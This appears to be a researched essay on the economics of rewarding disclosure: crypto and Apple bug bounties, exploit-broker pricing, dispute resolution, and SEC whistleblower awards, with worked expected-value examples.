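Injective's own rules may explain the figure. Immunefi's *Injective* (2025) lists up to $500,000 for critical flaws in the blockchain or its smart contracts, with no minimum, and up to $50,000 for critical flaws in websites and applications. Injective lists its core code under both blockchain and applications, but counts a flaw there as a blockchain flaw only if it directly affects how the network produces blocks or reaches agreement, and otherwise as an application flaw. If Injective applied that rule, $50,000 was the most the researcher could get for a flaw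 that could empty every account. The terms date from 3 December 2025, and Protos doesn't say when the researcher sent the report, so the same rule may not have applied.

Injective opened a new programme in June 2026, listed in Cantina's *Injective* (2026). It has the same $500,000 maximum, still shows no minimum, and requires a $50 deposit with each report.

Other projects have paid nothing. A startup called V12 says it reported a critical flaw to the exchange network THORChain, which fixed it quietly and then said its bounty had closed. THORChain told The Defiant that it had closed the programme before V12's report because of the volume of AI-generated submissions. V12 said it would publish further THORChain flaws, so THORChain may have lost the chance to fix them before they become public.

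### The choice between reporting and stealing

Consensys Diligence raises the obvious question of why anyone would accept 10% when they could take everything. For a person who cares only about average financial gain, reporting is better if

a × B > k × U − P

Here a is the chance that the project pays, B is the bounty, k is the chance of keeping the stolen funds, and U is their usable value. P is the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by what the person would pay to avoid it.

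U can be far below the balance. Most of the value on Injective was in the network's own token, whose price would probably collapse if a thief tried to sell it all. In September 2026 two researchers reported a flaw that could be used to create unlimited XRP, a currency whose existing coins were worth $86.5 billion, and received $250,000. Protos' *XRPL branded 'cheap' for paying infinite XRP exploiter just $250K* reports that the investigator ZachXBT called the payment cheap and warned that the next finder might steal instead. He may be right, but no thief could have sold anything like $86.5 billion of XRP.

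People who exploit bugs can be punished without going to prison. A US judge awarded the ICON Foundation, which supports another blockchain, $3.5 million in legal costs from its dispute with a user who had exploited a bug to obtain about 14 million of its tokens, according to the foundation's lawyers, Manatt.

Now suppose a flaw exposes $50 million. A thief could turn that into $20 million of usable money and has a 20% chance of keeping it. There is also a 40% chance of a conviction, which this person would pay $5 million to avoid. The average gain from stealing is

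0.2 × $20 million − 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million

These figures are invented. The table compares that $2 million with a 10% bounty, on the assumption that a project pays the bounty in full or not at all.

| Chance that the project pays | Average from reporting, no cap | Average from reporting, $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $1 million |
| 60% | $3 million | $600,000 |
| 30% | $1.5 million | $300,000 |

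Without a cap, reporting pays more on average than stealing as long as the chance of receiving the bounty is above 40%. A project can therefore advertise a $5 million bounty and still lose the report if it has a reputation for payment disputes. With the cap, stealing pays more on average even when the bounty is certain to be paid.

Risk aversion changes this a lot. Someone with $100,000 of other income and logarithmic utility would value a 20% chance of stealing $20 million at only about $189,000, even with no punishment, and a 30% chance of a $5 million bounty at about $225,000. A certain $1 million is far better than either. For a finder like this, a project gains more by paying reliably than by removing its cap. If the chance of collecting the $1 million falls below about 44%, theft becomes more attractive again.

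### Conscience, reputation and competition

Most people don't steal mainly because they think it is wrong, and the inequality leaves this out. One bug hunter told Akgul and colleagues that they report flaws whether or not anyone pays, because "I just want to make companies secure," and a person with that motive would never do the calculation.

Reporting also builds a reputation, which can bring work and invitations to private programmes. In the economic model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the company's best bounty for a severe flaw by 50 cents, because recognition partly substitutes for cash. Researchers can earn this recognition under a pseudonym, as satya0x did, but a thief has to stay hidden.

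Still, a project can't choose who finds its flaws, and one dishonest finder can empty a contract. Even a bounty too small to deter a thief helps, because it pays honest people to find flaws first. Suppose one thief and four honest researchers are searching for a flaw, all equally skilled. The thief has a 20% chance of finding it first. If a larger bounty attracts 15 more honest researchers, that chance falls to 5%. So the capped bounty in the example could be well worth offering, even though it fails the inequality.

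Breidenbach and colleagues designed a type of contract, called Hydra, that makes more use of this competition. It runs several independently written versions of the same program side by side. If their outputs differ, it stops and automatically pays a bounty to whoever exposed the difference. A thief would need a flaw that affects every version in the same way, and while the thief looks for one, somebody else may claim the bounty with a flaw in a single version.

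Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, in *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*, calculate how small the bounty can be. If the thief works as fast as all the honest researchers combined, the minimum is

bounty = balance / (1 + g)

where g is how many times rarer a shared flaw is than a flaw in only some versions. They estimate g at 4,400 for three versions, using an older experiment on ordinary software. For a contract holding $50 million, the minimum bounty would be about $11,400. The automatic payment also removes nearly all award risk, provided that nobody can see a claim coming and submit the same bug first, which the design prevents by hiding claims among ordinary transactions.

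One drawback is that developers have to write the contract three times and accept that it may stop without warning. Another is that anyone who found a flaw shared by all three versions would still gain more by stealing the money than by claiming the bounty.

### Making payment more certain

Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) notes that in an ordinary bounty, the researcher has to reveal the flaw before being paid. This puts the award at risk, and Immunefi has tried several ways to reduce that risk.

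The first is a set of published terms. To earn Immunefi's badge, a project must grade flaws by their impact, sign a contract that makes the bounty binding, and publish how much it has paid and how long it takes to resolve reports. It can reject a report of a flaw it already knew about only if it recorded the flaw beforehand. Otherwise, it must pay in full. Immunefi can then check the project's claim, which researchers usually can't do themselves. A project with a sliding scale for critical flaws must also set a minimum of $50,000 or a quarter of its maximum, whichever is lower. For a $500,000 maximum, that is $50,000, the amount Injective offered, so a researcher is guaranteed some payment but could still receive only a tenth of the maximum.

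Projects can also put money aside in a vault on Immunefi. One of the first two to do so, SSV, deposited $1 million. The project keeps control of the vault, so this is weaker than true escrow, in which a third party holds the money. Withdrawals are delayed, according to Dedaub (2024), which audited the system. But Immunefi acknowledged that year that a project could get around the delay by posing as a researcher and paying itself a reward, even after seeing that a request for arbitration was on its way. A vault shows that the project has the money today, but it becomes hard to empty only once arbitration begins.

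If mediation fails, the dispute can go to an arbitrator from the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation, whose binding decision courts in 172 countries can enforce. The researcher can remain pseudonymous. The process takes weeks or months. Fees start at £7,500 for claims of up to £1 million, according to Immunefi, though some credits are available. A researcher who has been offered $50,000 and believes the flaw is worth $500,000 should be willing to pay the fee even with a fairly small chance of winning. Arbitration makes much less sense for the median critical payment of $20,000. Projects also have to opt in, and the ones most likely to underpay have the least reason to do so.

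### Rescuing funds during an attack

Once an attack has started, a researcher may be able to save money only by using the same flaw to take it before the attacker does, which can look exactly like theft. The *Safe Harbor* agreement from the Security Alliance, a non-profit, lets projects authorise such rescues in advance. The rescuer must return the funds within 72 hours and earns 10% of the amount recovered, up to $1 million. A separate fund pays eligible researchers' legal fees. The agreement's 33 adopters can set their own reward limits. Lido, a service for earning interest on cryptocurrency, allows up to $2 million for each rescuer.

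The rescuer can be fairly sure of the amount, because the bounty is fixed beforehand and Security Alliance rules out negotiation. But an unsuccessful rescuer gets neither a reward nor legal protection because, according to The Red Guild's *Whitehat Safe Harbor*, the project cannot tell incompetence from malice. A skilled but cautious person may therefore decide not to attempt a rescue.

Security Alliance's *Whitehat Rescues* lists 24 rescues, some of them outside the agreement, that saved $77.7 million. *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the organisation is now struggling to raise money.

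### Does paying for returned money encourage theft?

Some projects have offered a "bounty" to people who stole from them. In August 2021 a hacker took more than $600 million from Poly Network, a cryptocurrency platform, and later returned most of it. Poly Network offered the hacker $500,000. Fortune (2021) reported the offer but not whether the hacker had accepted it.

The objection to such offers is that they make stealing safer. A thief who can't sell the stolen cryptocurrency, or who fears arrest, can return it for a reward. In the $50 million example, suppose the project would let a thief keep 10% and promise not to pursue them. An honest researcher with a 30% chance of being paid the $5 million bounty has an expected payout of $1.5 million. A thief can hold all $50 million until the project agrees to the $5 million, and so avoids the risk of not being paid.

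Once money has been stolen, it makes sense for a project to pay for its return. Giving up $5 million to recover $45 million is a good deal for its customers, even if the same policy encourages the next theft. Few people would believe a promise never to negotiate. A more credible approach is to pay clearly less for returning money than for reporting a flaw. Poly Network's offer was less than 0.1% of what the hacker had taken, so the money alone would have been a poor reason to steal. A thief may care more about avoiding prosecution, which a project can't guarantee because prosecutors don't have to honour its promise.

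Safe-harbour agreements avoid much of the problem by covering only attacks already under way and by setting a deadline and a fixed rate. Someone could still start an attack from one account and "rescue" the funds from another. That would be a serious risk if a rescue paid more, or more reliably, than an ordinary report, so a project that adopts safe harbour should make its ordinary bounty at least as large and as dependable.

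## Apple's top rewards and the market for exploits

An iPhone flaw rarely lets its finder steal money directly, as a smart contract flaw can, but some buyers will pay a lot for it. Spyware companies and government agencies buy exploits (working methods of attack) and keep the flaws secret so they can keep using them. Apple competes with these buyers for researchers' findings. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million and announced a way for researchers to prove how serious a finding is.

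### What Apple pays

The top reward is for a "zero-click" attack, which takes over a device without its owner doing anything. The attack has to reach the kernel, the core of the operating system. That usually means using several flaws in sequence, known as an exploit chain. Apple set these maximums from November 2025:

| Type of attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the owner | $1 million | $2 million |
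| Remote, with one click by the owner | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless, from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| On a locked device in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From a malicious app | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Apple adds 50% to a reward for a flaw that exists only in new code in a beta release, and 100% for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. An exploit chain that qualifies for both bonuses earns 150% extra, which raises a $2 million reward to $5 million. Apple advertises a maximum above $5 million, but it pays more than that only through a further bonus at its "sole discretion". The $2 million reward and the bonuses were still in force in August 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

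Apple's rewards rise steeply as an attack gets further. In the Safari browser, running code in the part that displays web pages earns $10,000, breaking out of that part's restrictions earns $300,000, and reaching the kernel earns $1 million. Apple also offers large sums for attacks nobody has yet shown it, such as $1 million for broad unauthorised access to its iCloud storage service. It pays $1,000 for reports of minor problems that it decides to fix anyway. Many of these reports are a newcomer's first, and Apple says it wants newcomers to have an encouraging experience.

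By October 2025 Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since opening its bounty to the public in 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Apple mentioned several rewards of $500,000 but none of $1 million, then its top listed reward. In an earlier post, Apple reported a total of nearly $20 million by October 2022, so payments averaged only about $5 million a year over the next three years. These totals are consistent with Apple's devices becoming harder to break into, but also with researchers taking their findings elsewhere.

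Apple says the spyware chains it wants to compete with cost millions of dollars to develop. If so, even a $2 million reward may not cover the cost of building one from scratch, and it will mostly attract people who already have part of a chain or know a cheaper way to build one.

### Proving how far an exploit reached

According to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025), Apple used to decide most rewards after fixing the flaw, and researchers often waited months to be paid. Apple now has a faster route for some findings, which uses "Target Flags" built into its operating systems. It took the idea from hacking competitions in which players capture a hidden flag.

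Each flag corresponds to a level of control over the device, such as reading and writing any part of its memory or running the attacker's own code. A researcher captures the flag with an exploit and sends both to Apple. Apple's software can check the flag, and an engineer confirms the report. Apple then tells the researcher the reward amount and pays it in an upcoming payment cycle, even if it hasn't fixed the flaw.

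This removes much of the argument over severity. Suppose a researcher has an exploit chain that reaches the kernel, worth $2 million, but sees a 20% chance that Apple will grade it as reaching only "user space", where ordinary programs run, and pay $350,000. The expected payment is $1.67 million. With $100,000 of other income and logarithmic utility, the researcher values the uncertain reward at only about $1.44 million. A flag that proves the chain reaches the kernel raises the reward's value to the researcher by about $560,000 and Apple's expected payment by $330,000.

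The benefit applies to smaller findings too. A researcher whose Mac app gets past the system's privacy controls earns $5,000 for capturing the flag, but only $1,000 for reaching protected data, such as photos, without it. The researcher can therefore test which reward a finding qualifies for before submitting it.

Flags don't cover every category, and they can't show that a finding is new. Apple pays only for the first complete report of a flaw, so a researcher can capture the right flag and still earn nothing. Apple can also rule reports ineligible. For reports without a flag, Apple still decides on the reward after it fixes the flaw. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days.

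### How brokers pay for exploits

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments and their suppliers. Some publish price ranges. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for a chain of exploits that could break into an iPhone. These figures are like the maximum rewards in a bounty table, because the broker still tests the exploit and negotiates the price.

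Buyers pay more for a flaw if the seller promises not to sell it to anyone else or report it. Without that promise, the seller can sell to several buyers, but each new user makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team bought a flaw in Adobe's Flash software for $45,000 on non-exclusive terms and paid in instalments, according to emails that hackers later leaked.

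Instalments usually stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw. This protects the buyer from paying millions for something that stops working a week later. It also gives the seller a financial reason to keep the flaw secret after the sale.

Suppose a broker offers $5 million for a chain that would earn $2 million from Apple. The broker pays $1 million at once and $500,000 at the end of each of the next eight quarters, as long as the flaw still works. If the chance of a fix is f in every quarter, the expected payment in millions of dollars is

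E = 1 + 0.5 × [(1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)⁸]

The last column below shows what the offer is worth to someone with $100,000 of other income and logarithmic utility, ignoring interest:

| Chance of a fix each quarter | Chance of receiving all $5 million | Expected payment | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | $4.20 million | $3.89 million |
| 15% | 27% | $3.06 million | $2.66 million |
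| 30% | 6% | $2.10 million | $1.84 million |
| 50% | 0.4% | $1.50 million | $1.39 million |

At a 30% chance of a fix each quarter, the broker's offer is worth more on average than a certain $2 million, but this seller would still prefer Apple's money. At 15%, the broker's offer is clearly better. The seller can't control the chance of a fix. A customer who uses the exploit carelessly may expose it, and the seller can do little to check a broker's claim that the exploit has stopped working.

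Apple can therefore reduce the value of a broker's offer without matching it. If higher rewards bring more researchers to the same code, someone is more likely to report the flaw that the broker has bought. Raising the chance of a fix each quarter from 15% to 30% cuts the expected value of the broker's offer by almost $1 million.

Apple's reward can also be uncertain. If there is a 20% chance that Apple rejects the chain as a duplicate, the $2 million reward is worth about $1.04 million to this researcher, which is less than the broker's offer in every row.

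### Reporting a flaw or holding it

A researcher who has only part of an exploit chain may earn more by waiting to report it until the chain is complete. Apple tries to discourage this by paying for the part as soon as the researcher shows what it can do. If the researcher completes the chain before Apple releases the relevant fix, they can send a new report and Apple will consider paying more.

Suppose someone can already break out of Safari's restrictions, which is worth $300,000, and is looking for a way into the kernel, which would bring the total to $1 million. In this example, if they report the Safari flaw now, they have a 20% chance of completing the chain before Apple fixes it. If they hold it for a year, they have a 40% chance of completing the chain, a 30% chance of failing but still being able to report the Safari flaw, and a 30% chance that the flaw becomes worthless because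 Apple fixes it or somebody else reports it.

| Choice | Average payment | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Report now, with no later top-up | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Report now, under Apple's rule | $440,000 | $390,000 |
| Hold the flaw for a year | $490,000 | $296,000 |

The certainty equivalents again assume $100,000 of other income and logarithmic utility. Without the top-up, this researcher would be nearly indifferent between reporting and holding. Apple's rule makes reporting clearly better, though someone who cared only about the average payoff would still hold. Apple promises only to reassess the reward, so researchers who doubt it will pay the full difference will give the rule less weight.

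### What researchers actually do

Almost all the measured evidence is about people who report bugs. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* reviews *Fixing a Hole*, a study of 61 programmes on HackerOne over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7% of participants who sold ten or more bugs accounted for 39% of the paid bounties. The top 1% earned an average of $16,544 a year on HackerOne and $34,255 at Facebook. These people kept reporting for modest sums, probably alongside other jobs. It is unclear from the data whether any of them also sold exploits to brokers.

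Trail of Bits, a consultancy whose security audits compete with bounties, says there is no evidence that researchers compare bounties with offers from the offensive market and take the highest. It thinks the choice between the two is mostly a moral one. CyberScoop's *The bug bounty market has some flaws of its own* adds that selling to that market brings no public credit and that some researchers dislike working in a legally grey area.

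Google received more reports of serious flaws after it raised its bounties in 2024, but its records can't show whether any of those flaws would otherwise have been sold to brokers. Nobody seems to have measured how often finders sell or hold flaws, or whether they do so more often when bounties are paid late.

Surveys and interviews cover delay and unpredictability better, but they rely on self-reports. Bug hunters complain most about slow replies, and a few say that disputes make them less willing to report. People who sell exploits have good reason not to tell an interviewer, so these studies probably undercount them.

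The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The Italian startup Bynario found a flaw that gave full control of a Mac, but Apple's submission cap stopped the company from reporting it, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Alfredo Pesoli, who heads Bynario, estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. Bynario didn't say that anyone had offered to buy it, and Apple has since begun reviewing Bynario's submissions.

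Mysk, a security research team, stopped using Apple's bounty program after a dispute over whether one of its reports was a duplicate. It reported a Mac flaw in October 2025, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. At the end of May, Apple told the team that the report was a duplicate and would earn nothing. In posts collected in *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026), the team says it had spent months explaining the flaw and doubts that anyone else had found it. Rambler's *Белые хакеры заявили об уходе из программы поиска уязвимостей Apple* reports that Mysk objected less to losing the money than to the lack of transparency. The team plans to withhold serious flaws from Apple and may publish minor ones.

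In November 2026 another researcher, dawgyg, called Apple's programme the worst they had worked on and announced that they would publish everything from four months of research. Under Apple's rules, anyone who publishes before a fix loses the reward. This deters publication only while a researcher still expects to be paid, so it gives researchers no reason to withhold findings that Apple has already refused to reward.

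### Six Windows flaws published without warning

The best-documented recent case of publication after a dispute involves Microsoft. In April 2026, someone calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse began publishing exploits for flaws Microsoft hadn't fixed. They had published six by late May, including ways to take control of a Windows computer and to open drives encrypted with BitLocker. Attackers later used at least three of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*.

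The researcher claimed that Microsoft had refused to communicate and complained of getting "zero pennies", which Tom's Hardware says probably refers to unpaid bounties. Microsoft said the releases had put customers at unnecessary risk. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* reports that Microsoft credited two other people with finding one of the six flaws, so the bounty for that one may have been due to someone else.

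The dispute was about the researcher's former job at Microsoft as well as bounties. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* that the researcher identified himself in September as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft employee. By his account, summarised in Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026), Microsoft dismissed him a few months before he would have gained permanent residence in Germany. He says he turned down €55,000 plus a year's salary because he wanted to stay in the country, then lost in court. He also admitted that he had lied when he claimed earlier that Microsoft had sued him.

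Naceri says he had already refused a substantial sum, so the case is poor evidence that a larger bounty would prevent publication. It does show how much damage one skilled person with a grievance can do.

### How large the best bounty is in theory

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* models a race between ethical researchers and criminals to find a severe flaw. The company chooses its bounty first. Everyone then decides how hard to search, and only the first finder gains anything. A larger bounty makes the ethical researchers search harder, so criminals are less likely to win. The company's best bounty is

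p = ½ × [L + (c_w / c_b) × G − r] − ½ × [(m + n)(m + n − 1) / m] × (c_w / K)

L is what a breach would cost the company, G is what a criminal would gain, and r is the value of the recognition an ethical researcher gets. Search effort costs c_w for ethical researchers and c_b for criminals. There are n ethical researchers and m criminals, and K is the chance that the software contains a severe flaw at release.

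The first half of the formula measures the stakes. The second half is larger when extra money leads to little extra searching, because effort is expensive or there is probably nothing to find. In an invented example, a breach costs $10 million, a criminal gains $3 million and recognition is worth $200,000. There are four ethical researchers and two criminals, both search costs are $300,000, and K is 50%.

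| Situation | Best bounty |
|---|---|
| Starting example | $1.9 million |
| A breach costs $12 million | $2.9 million |
| A criminal gains $3.5 million | $2.15 million |
| Recognition is worth $400,000 | $1.8 million |
| The chance of a severe flaw is 40% | $775,000 |

The best bounty in the starting example is well below the criminal's $3 million gain because people in the model can't change sides. An ethical researcher never sells, so the company only has to pay enough to make them search hard. If finders do compare offers, the company may have to pay much more.

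The last row conflicts with what Apple and Google have done. In the model, the bounty should fall as severe flaws become rarer, and in this example the company should offer nothing once K drops below about 35%. Apple and Google both raised rewards, citing the growing difficulty of finding flaws as a reason. The main version of the model fixes the number of researchers, so it leaves out those who would stop searching if their odds got worse. Security improvements can also raise the price of the remaining exploits, and a higher G raises the best bounty.

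The paper also covers award risk in a footnote. If the company wrongly downgrades a share φ of severe findings, researchers act as though the bounty and recognition together were worth only (1 − φ)(p + r). With a 20% downgrade rate, the company in the starting example would have to advertise about $2.4 million to get the same effort as a reliably paid $1.9 million. This comparison is another way to estimate the dollar value of Apple's flags.

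A second model, *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, lets finders choose between claiming the bounty and using the flaw elsewhere. A bounty then turns some potential attackers into reporters and adds to the company's own search. Security improves overall, but those who still prefer to attack may search harder. Both models assume that finders care only about average payments, so neither can show whether researchers would prefer Apple's single payment to a broker's instalments.

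### Do large bounties draw people away from fixing flaws?

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty programme, objects that very large rewards could leave software companies short of people to repair and maintain code. After Microsoft offered $250,000 for new kinds of hardware flaw, CyberScoop quoted her warning that if hunting bugs pays considerably more than repairing them, "there will be nobody left to fix them". Someone doing tedious maintenance for a salary equal to about one bounty might quit over a minor frustration.

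Alex Ionescu, a security architect, replied that the risk keeps most skilled people in their jobs. Companies rarely pay the maximum, a serious flaw can take months or years to find, and someone else may report it first. US employees who quit would also give up health insurance and pension contributions. He thought bounties would have to reach $500,000 to $1 million before highly skilled American programmers reconsidered.

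Apple's rewards have now passed that level, but an advertised $2 million is much less certain than a salary. A 15% chance each year of a $2 million reward would match a $300,000 job on average earnings. But someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 of other income would need a chance of about 52% to find the two equally attractive, and hardly anyone has odds that good.

The uncertainty that discourages bounty hunters therefore also helps companies keep their maintainers. If Apple added a guaranteed $150,000 a year, the chance this person needed would fall to about 23%. Moussouris's objection is stronger against schemes that pay people to search than against a large prize that few will win. *Fixing a Hole*, which she co-wrote, recommends grants for talented researchers even if they find nothing.

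Ionescu was more worried about small bounties in countries with lower wages. A single payment of $5,000 or $10,000 can equal a year's pay for a developer there, so bug hunting may draw people away from learning to build software. Neither he nor Moussouris gave figures for how many people had changed careers.

Companies may also spend less on preventing flaws. Justin Brookman of the Consumers Union told CyberScoop that companies weren't investing enough in writing secure code. In the main version of the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, a company with a worthwhile bounty releases its software earlier, after less testing, because outsiders will catch some of the remaining flaws. According to the paper, this may not happen if the company is slow to check reports and release fixes.

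## Whistleblower awards at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has less reason to underpay than Apple and Google do. Apple and Google decide what a finding is worth and pay for it themselves, so they save money whenever they grade one low. The SEC gives people who report fraud a share of what it collects from the offender, and it pays every award from a fund filled by offenders' payments. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

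### From tip to payment

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whistleblowers earn 10 to 30% of the money collected if their information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. If several people qualify in one case, they split that share. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the person must also come forward before the authorities ask about the matter, and the information must come from their own knowledge or analysis and contribute to the case.

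The SEC pays a higher percentage if the information was important, the whistleblower kept helping investigators, investors were still losing money, or the whistleblower also reported the problem inside the company. It pays less to people who waited too long, took part in the wrongdoing or undermined their employer's reporting system. Since December 2020, it has presumed that a whistleblower with none of these faults should get the full 30%, as long as the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million. It can still pay less if the person gave only limited help. Someone who reported promptly and cooperated can therefore predict the percentage fairly well when the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million, 30% of which is $5 million.

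The amount collected is much harder to predict. An offender who owes $10 million might pay only $1 million, which would leave the whistleblower with $100,000 to $300,000. In June 2026 the SEC awarded a company's chief compliance officer the maximum 30%, but had nothing to pay because it had not yet collected any money. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the case in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026).

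Payment is also slow. After a case ends with large enough sanctions, the SEC posts a notice and whistleblowers apply for an award. Staff issue a preliminary decision, which applicants can contest, and the Commission then issues a final order. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) concerns a claim arising from the SEC's September 2023 action against DWS, an investment manager. Staff reached a preliminary decision in November 2024, and the final order followed in April 2026, more than two and a half years after the action. By May the claim was before a federal appeals court. The investigation before an action can add years to the wait. At an interest rate of 8%, $1 million paid after five years is worth about $680,000 today.

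The SEC's accounts also reflect the lag. In the year to September 2025, the agency awarded about $60 million but paid out $170 million, much of it for awards made in earlier years.

### The odds and the spread of awards

| Year to September | Tips | People awarded money | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
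| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the 2026 totals, and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives the tip count. There was one award for every 400 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide to anyone's chances, because awards usually follow tips from several years earlier and one person can send many tips. The 2026 awards come to about one for every 190 of the 12,322 tips from 2022.

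The awards are also very uneven. According to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people in fiscal year 2026 by early August. Three people received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, nearly 90% of the total, and the other 22 averaged about $500,000. The record award, $279 million to one person in May 2023, was nearly half of that year's total.

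The timing of awards is also erratic. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It then awarded roughly $70 million in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year.

Most people who apply for an award don't get one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied 275 people and approved 48, so about 15% of those who received a final decision succeeded. Many of those denied had probably sent tips with little connection to the case. But in April 2026 an appeals court ordered the SEC to explain better why it had refused someone whose information led to a successful case (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Orders SEC Rethink Of Whistleblower Claim*).

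A whistleblower's chance of an award also depends on how many cases the SEC chooses to bring. Its enforcement actions fell from 784 in fiscal 2023 to 348 in 2026. Someone who submits good evidence today may earn nothing because the SEC has other priorities, and better award rules would not change that.

### Paying for disclosure

Whistleblowers usually know about the fraud already, often from their job, so they run less risk than bug hunters of searching and finding nothing. The award therefore has to compensate them more for what may happen after the report, such as losing their job, than for time spent searching. Outsiders can also win awards for original analysis, and their position is closer to a bug hunter's.

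Suppose an employee earns $100,000 a year and could win $2.4 million, the average award in 2026. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the employer finds out, which would cost the employee half of that year's income. The table gives the smallest chance of an award that makes reporting worthwhile.

| Situation | Indifferent to risk | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.0% | 9.7% |
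| Award doubled to $4.8 million | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Chance of retaliation halved to 25% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Doubling the award and halving the risk of retaliation are equally good for an employee who cares only about the average outcome. Halving the risk helps a risk-averse employee far more, because a second $2.4 million adds much less satisfaction than the first, while the lost income hurts just as much. The example leaves out careers that never recover, and including them would make protection even more valuable.

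Evidence on what whistleblowers actually lose comes mostly from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to trace the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had filed these lawsuits. They estimate that a whistleblower can expect to receive about $140,000, which helps make up for lost income but is less than a year and a half's pay for the employee in the example.

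### Whether larger rewards bring more reports

The best field evidence on the size of rewards comes from *Cash‐for‐Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which used appeals-court decisions that increased what whistleblowers stood to gain under the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after those decisions. This comparison is somewhat cleaner than Google's before-and-after figures, because judges ruling on a point of law are less likely to have been responding to a trend in whistleblowing.

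In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to report law-breaking that benefited a firm at the public's expense. They varied the financial reward and whether participants could expect others to approve or disapprove of their choice. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken the social motives. This should somewhat reassure a sponsor who worries that cash would put off conscientious people, although the stakes in a laboratory are tiny compared with a career.

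Rewards may not be the most effective way to encourage reporting, however. In another experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a plain instruction to report all increased whistleblowing, and that fines had the largest effect. People harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or had profited.

Rewards can also discourage reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin describes a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. The offer of money discouraged reporting among employees who saw examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, but not among those who were guaranteed that their reports would have no consequences. Fiorin concludes that people dislike taking money for harming others. Someone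 who reports a software flaw rarely gets a colleague punished, so this is less of a worry for bug bounties than for rewards for reporting fraud.

### False tips

The most obvious objection to large rewards is that they attract false reports, and the SEC does receive many useless ones. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers are seeing a surge of tips because of AI, though they expect some to produce strong cases. The annual total hasn't risen, but a change in how many tips those two people send could easily hide a surge from everyone else.

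The False Claims Act study is more reassuring. Dey and colleagues found that with larger rewards, the government joined a larger share of lawsuits and a larger share settled, which suggests that the rewards did not mainly attract weak cases. The government's investigations also became longer, which may mean that the cases deserved more attention. But a lawsuit takes far more work than a tip, and that work screens out many baseless claims. A bug bounty that accepts reports written by AI in a minute has no such screen, so the finding may not apply to it.

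### Waiting for the sanction to grow

A percentage award can also give whistleblowers a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a report now would lead to $10 million in sanctions and a 30% award of $3 million. If the fraud continues for another year, the sanctions will reach $15 million and a 30% award will be $4.5 million. To cancel the gain from waiting, the SEC would have to cut the award to 20%, or to 25% if there is a 20% chance that somebody else reports first and takes the whole award. The SEC can't go below 10%, so if the sanctions would more than triple and nobody else is likely to report first, the whistleblower would earn more by waiting, even at the minimum percentage.

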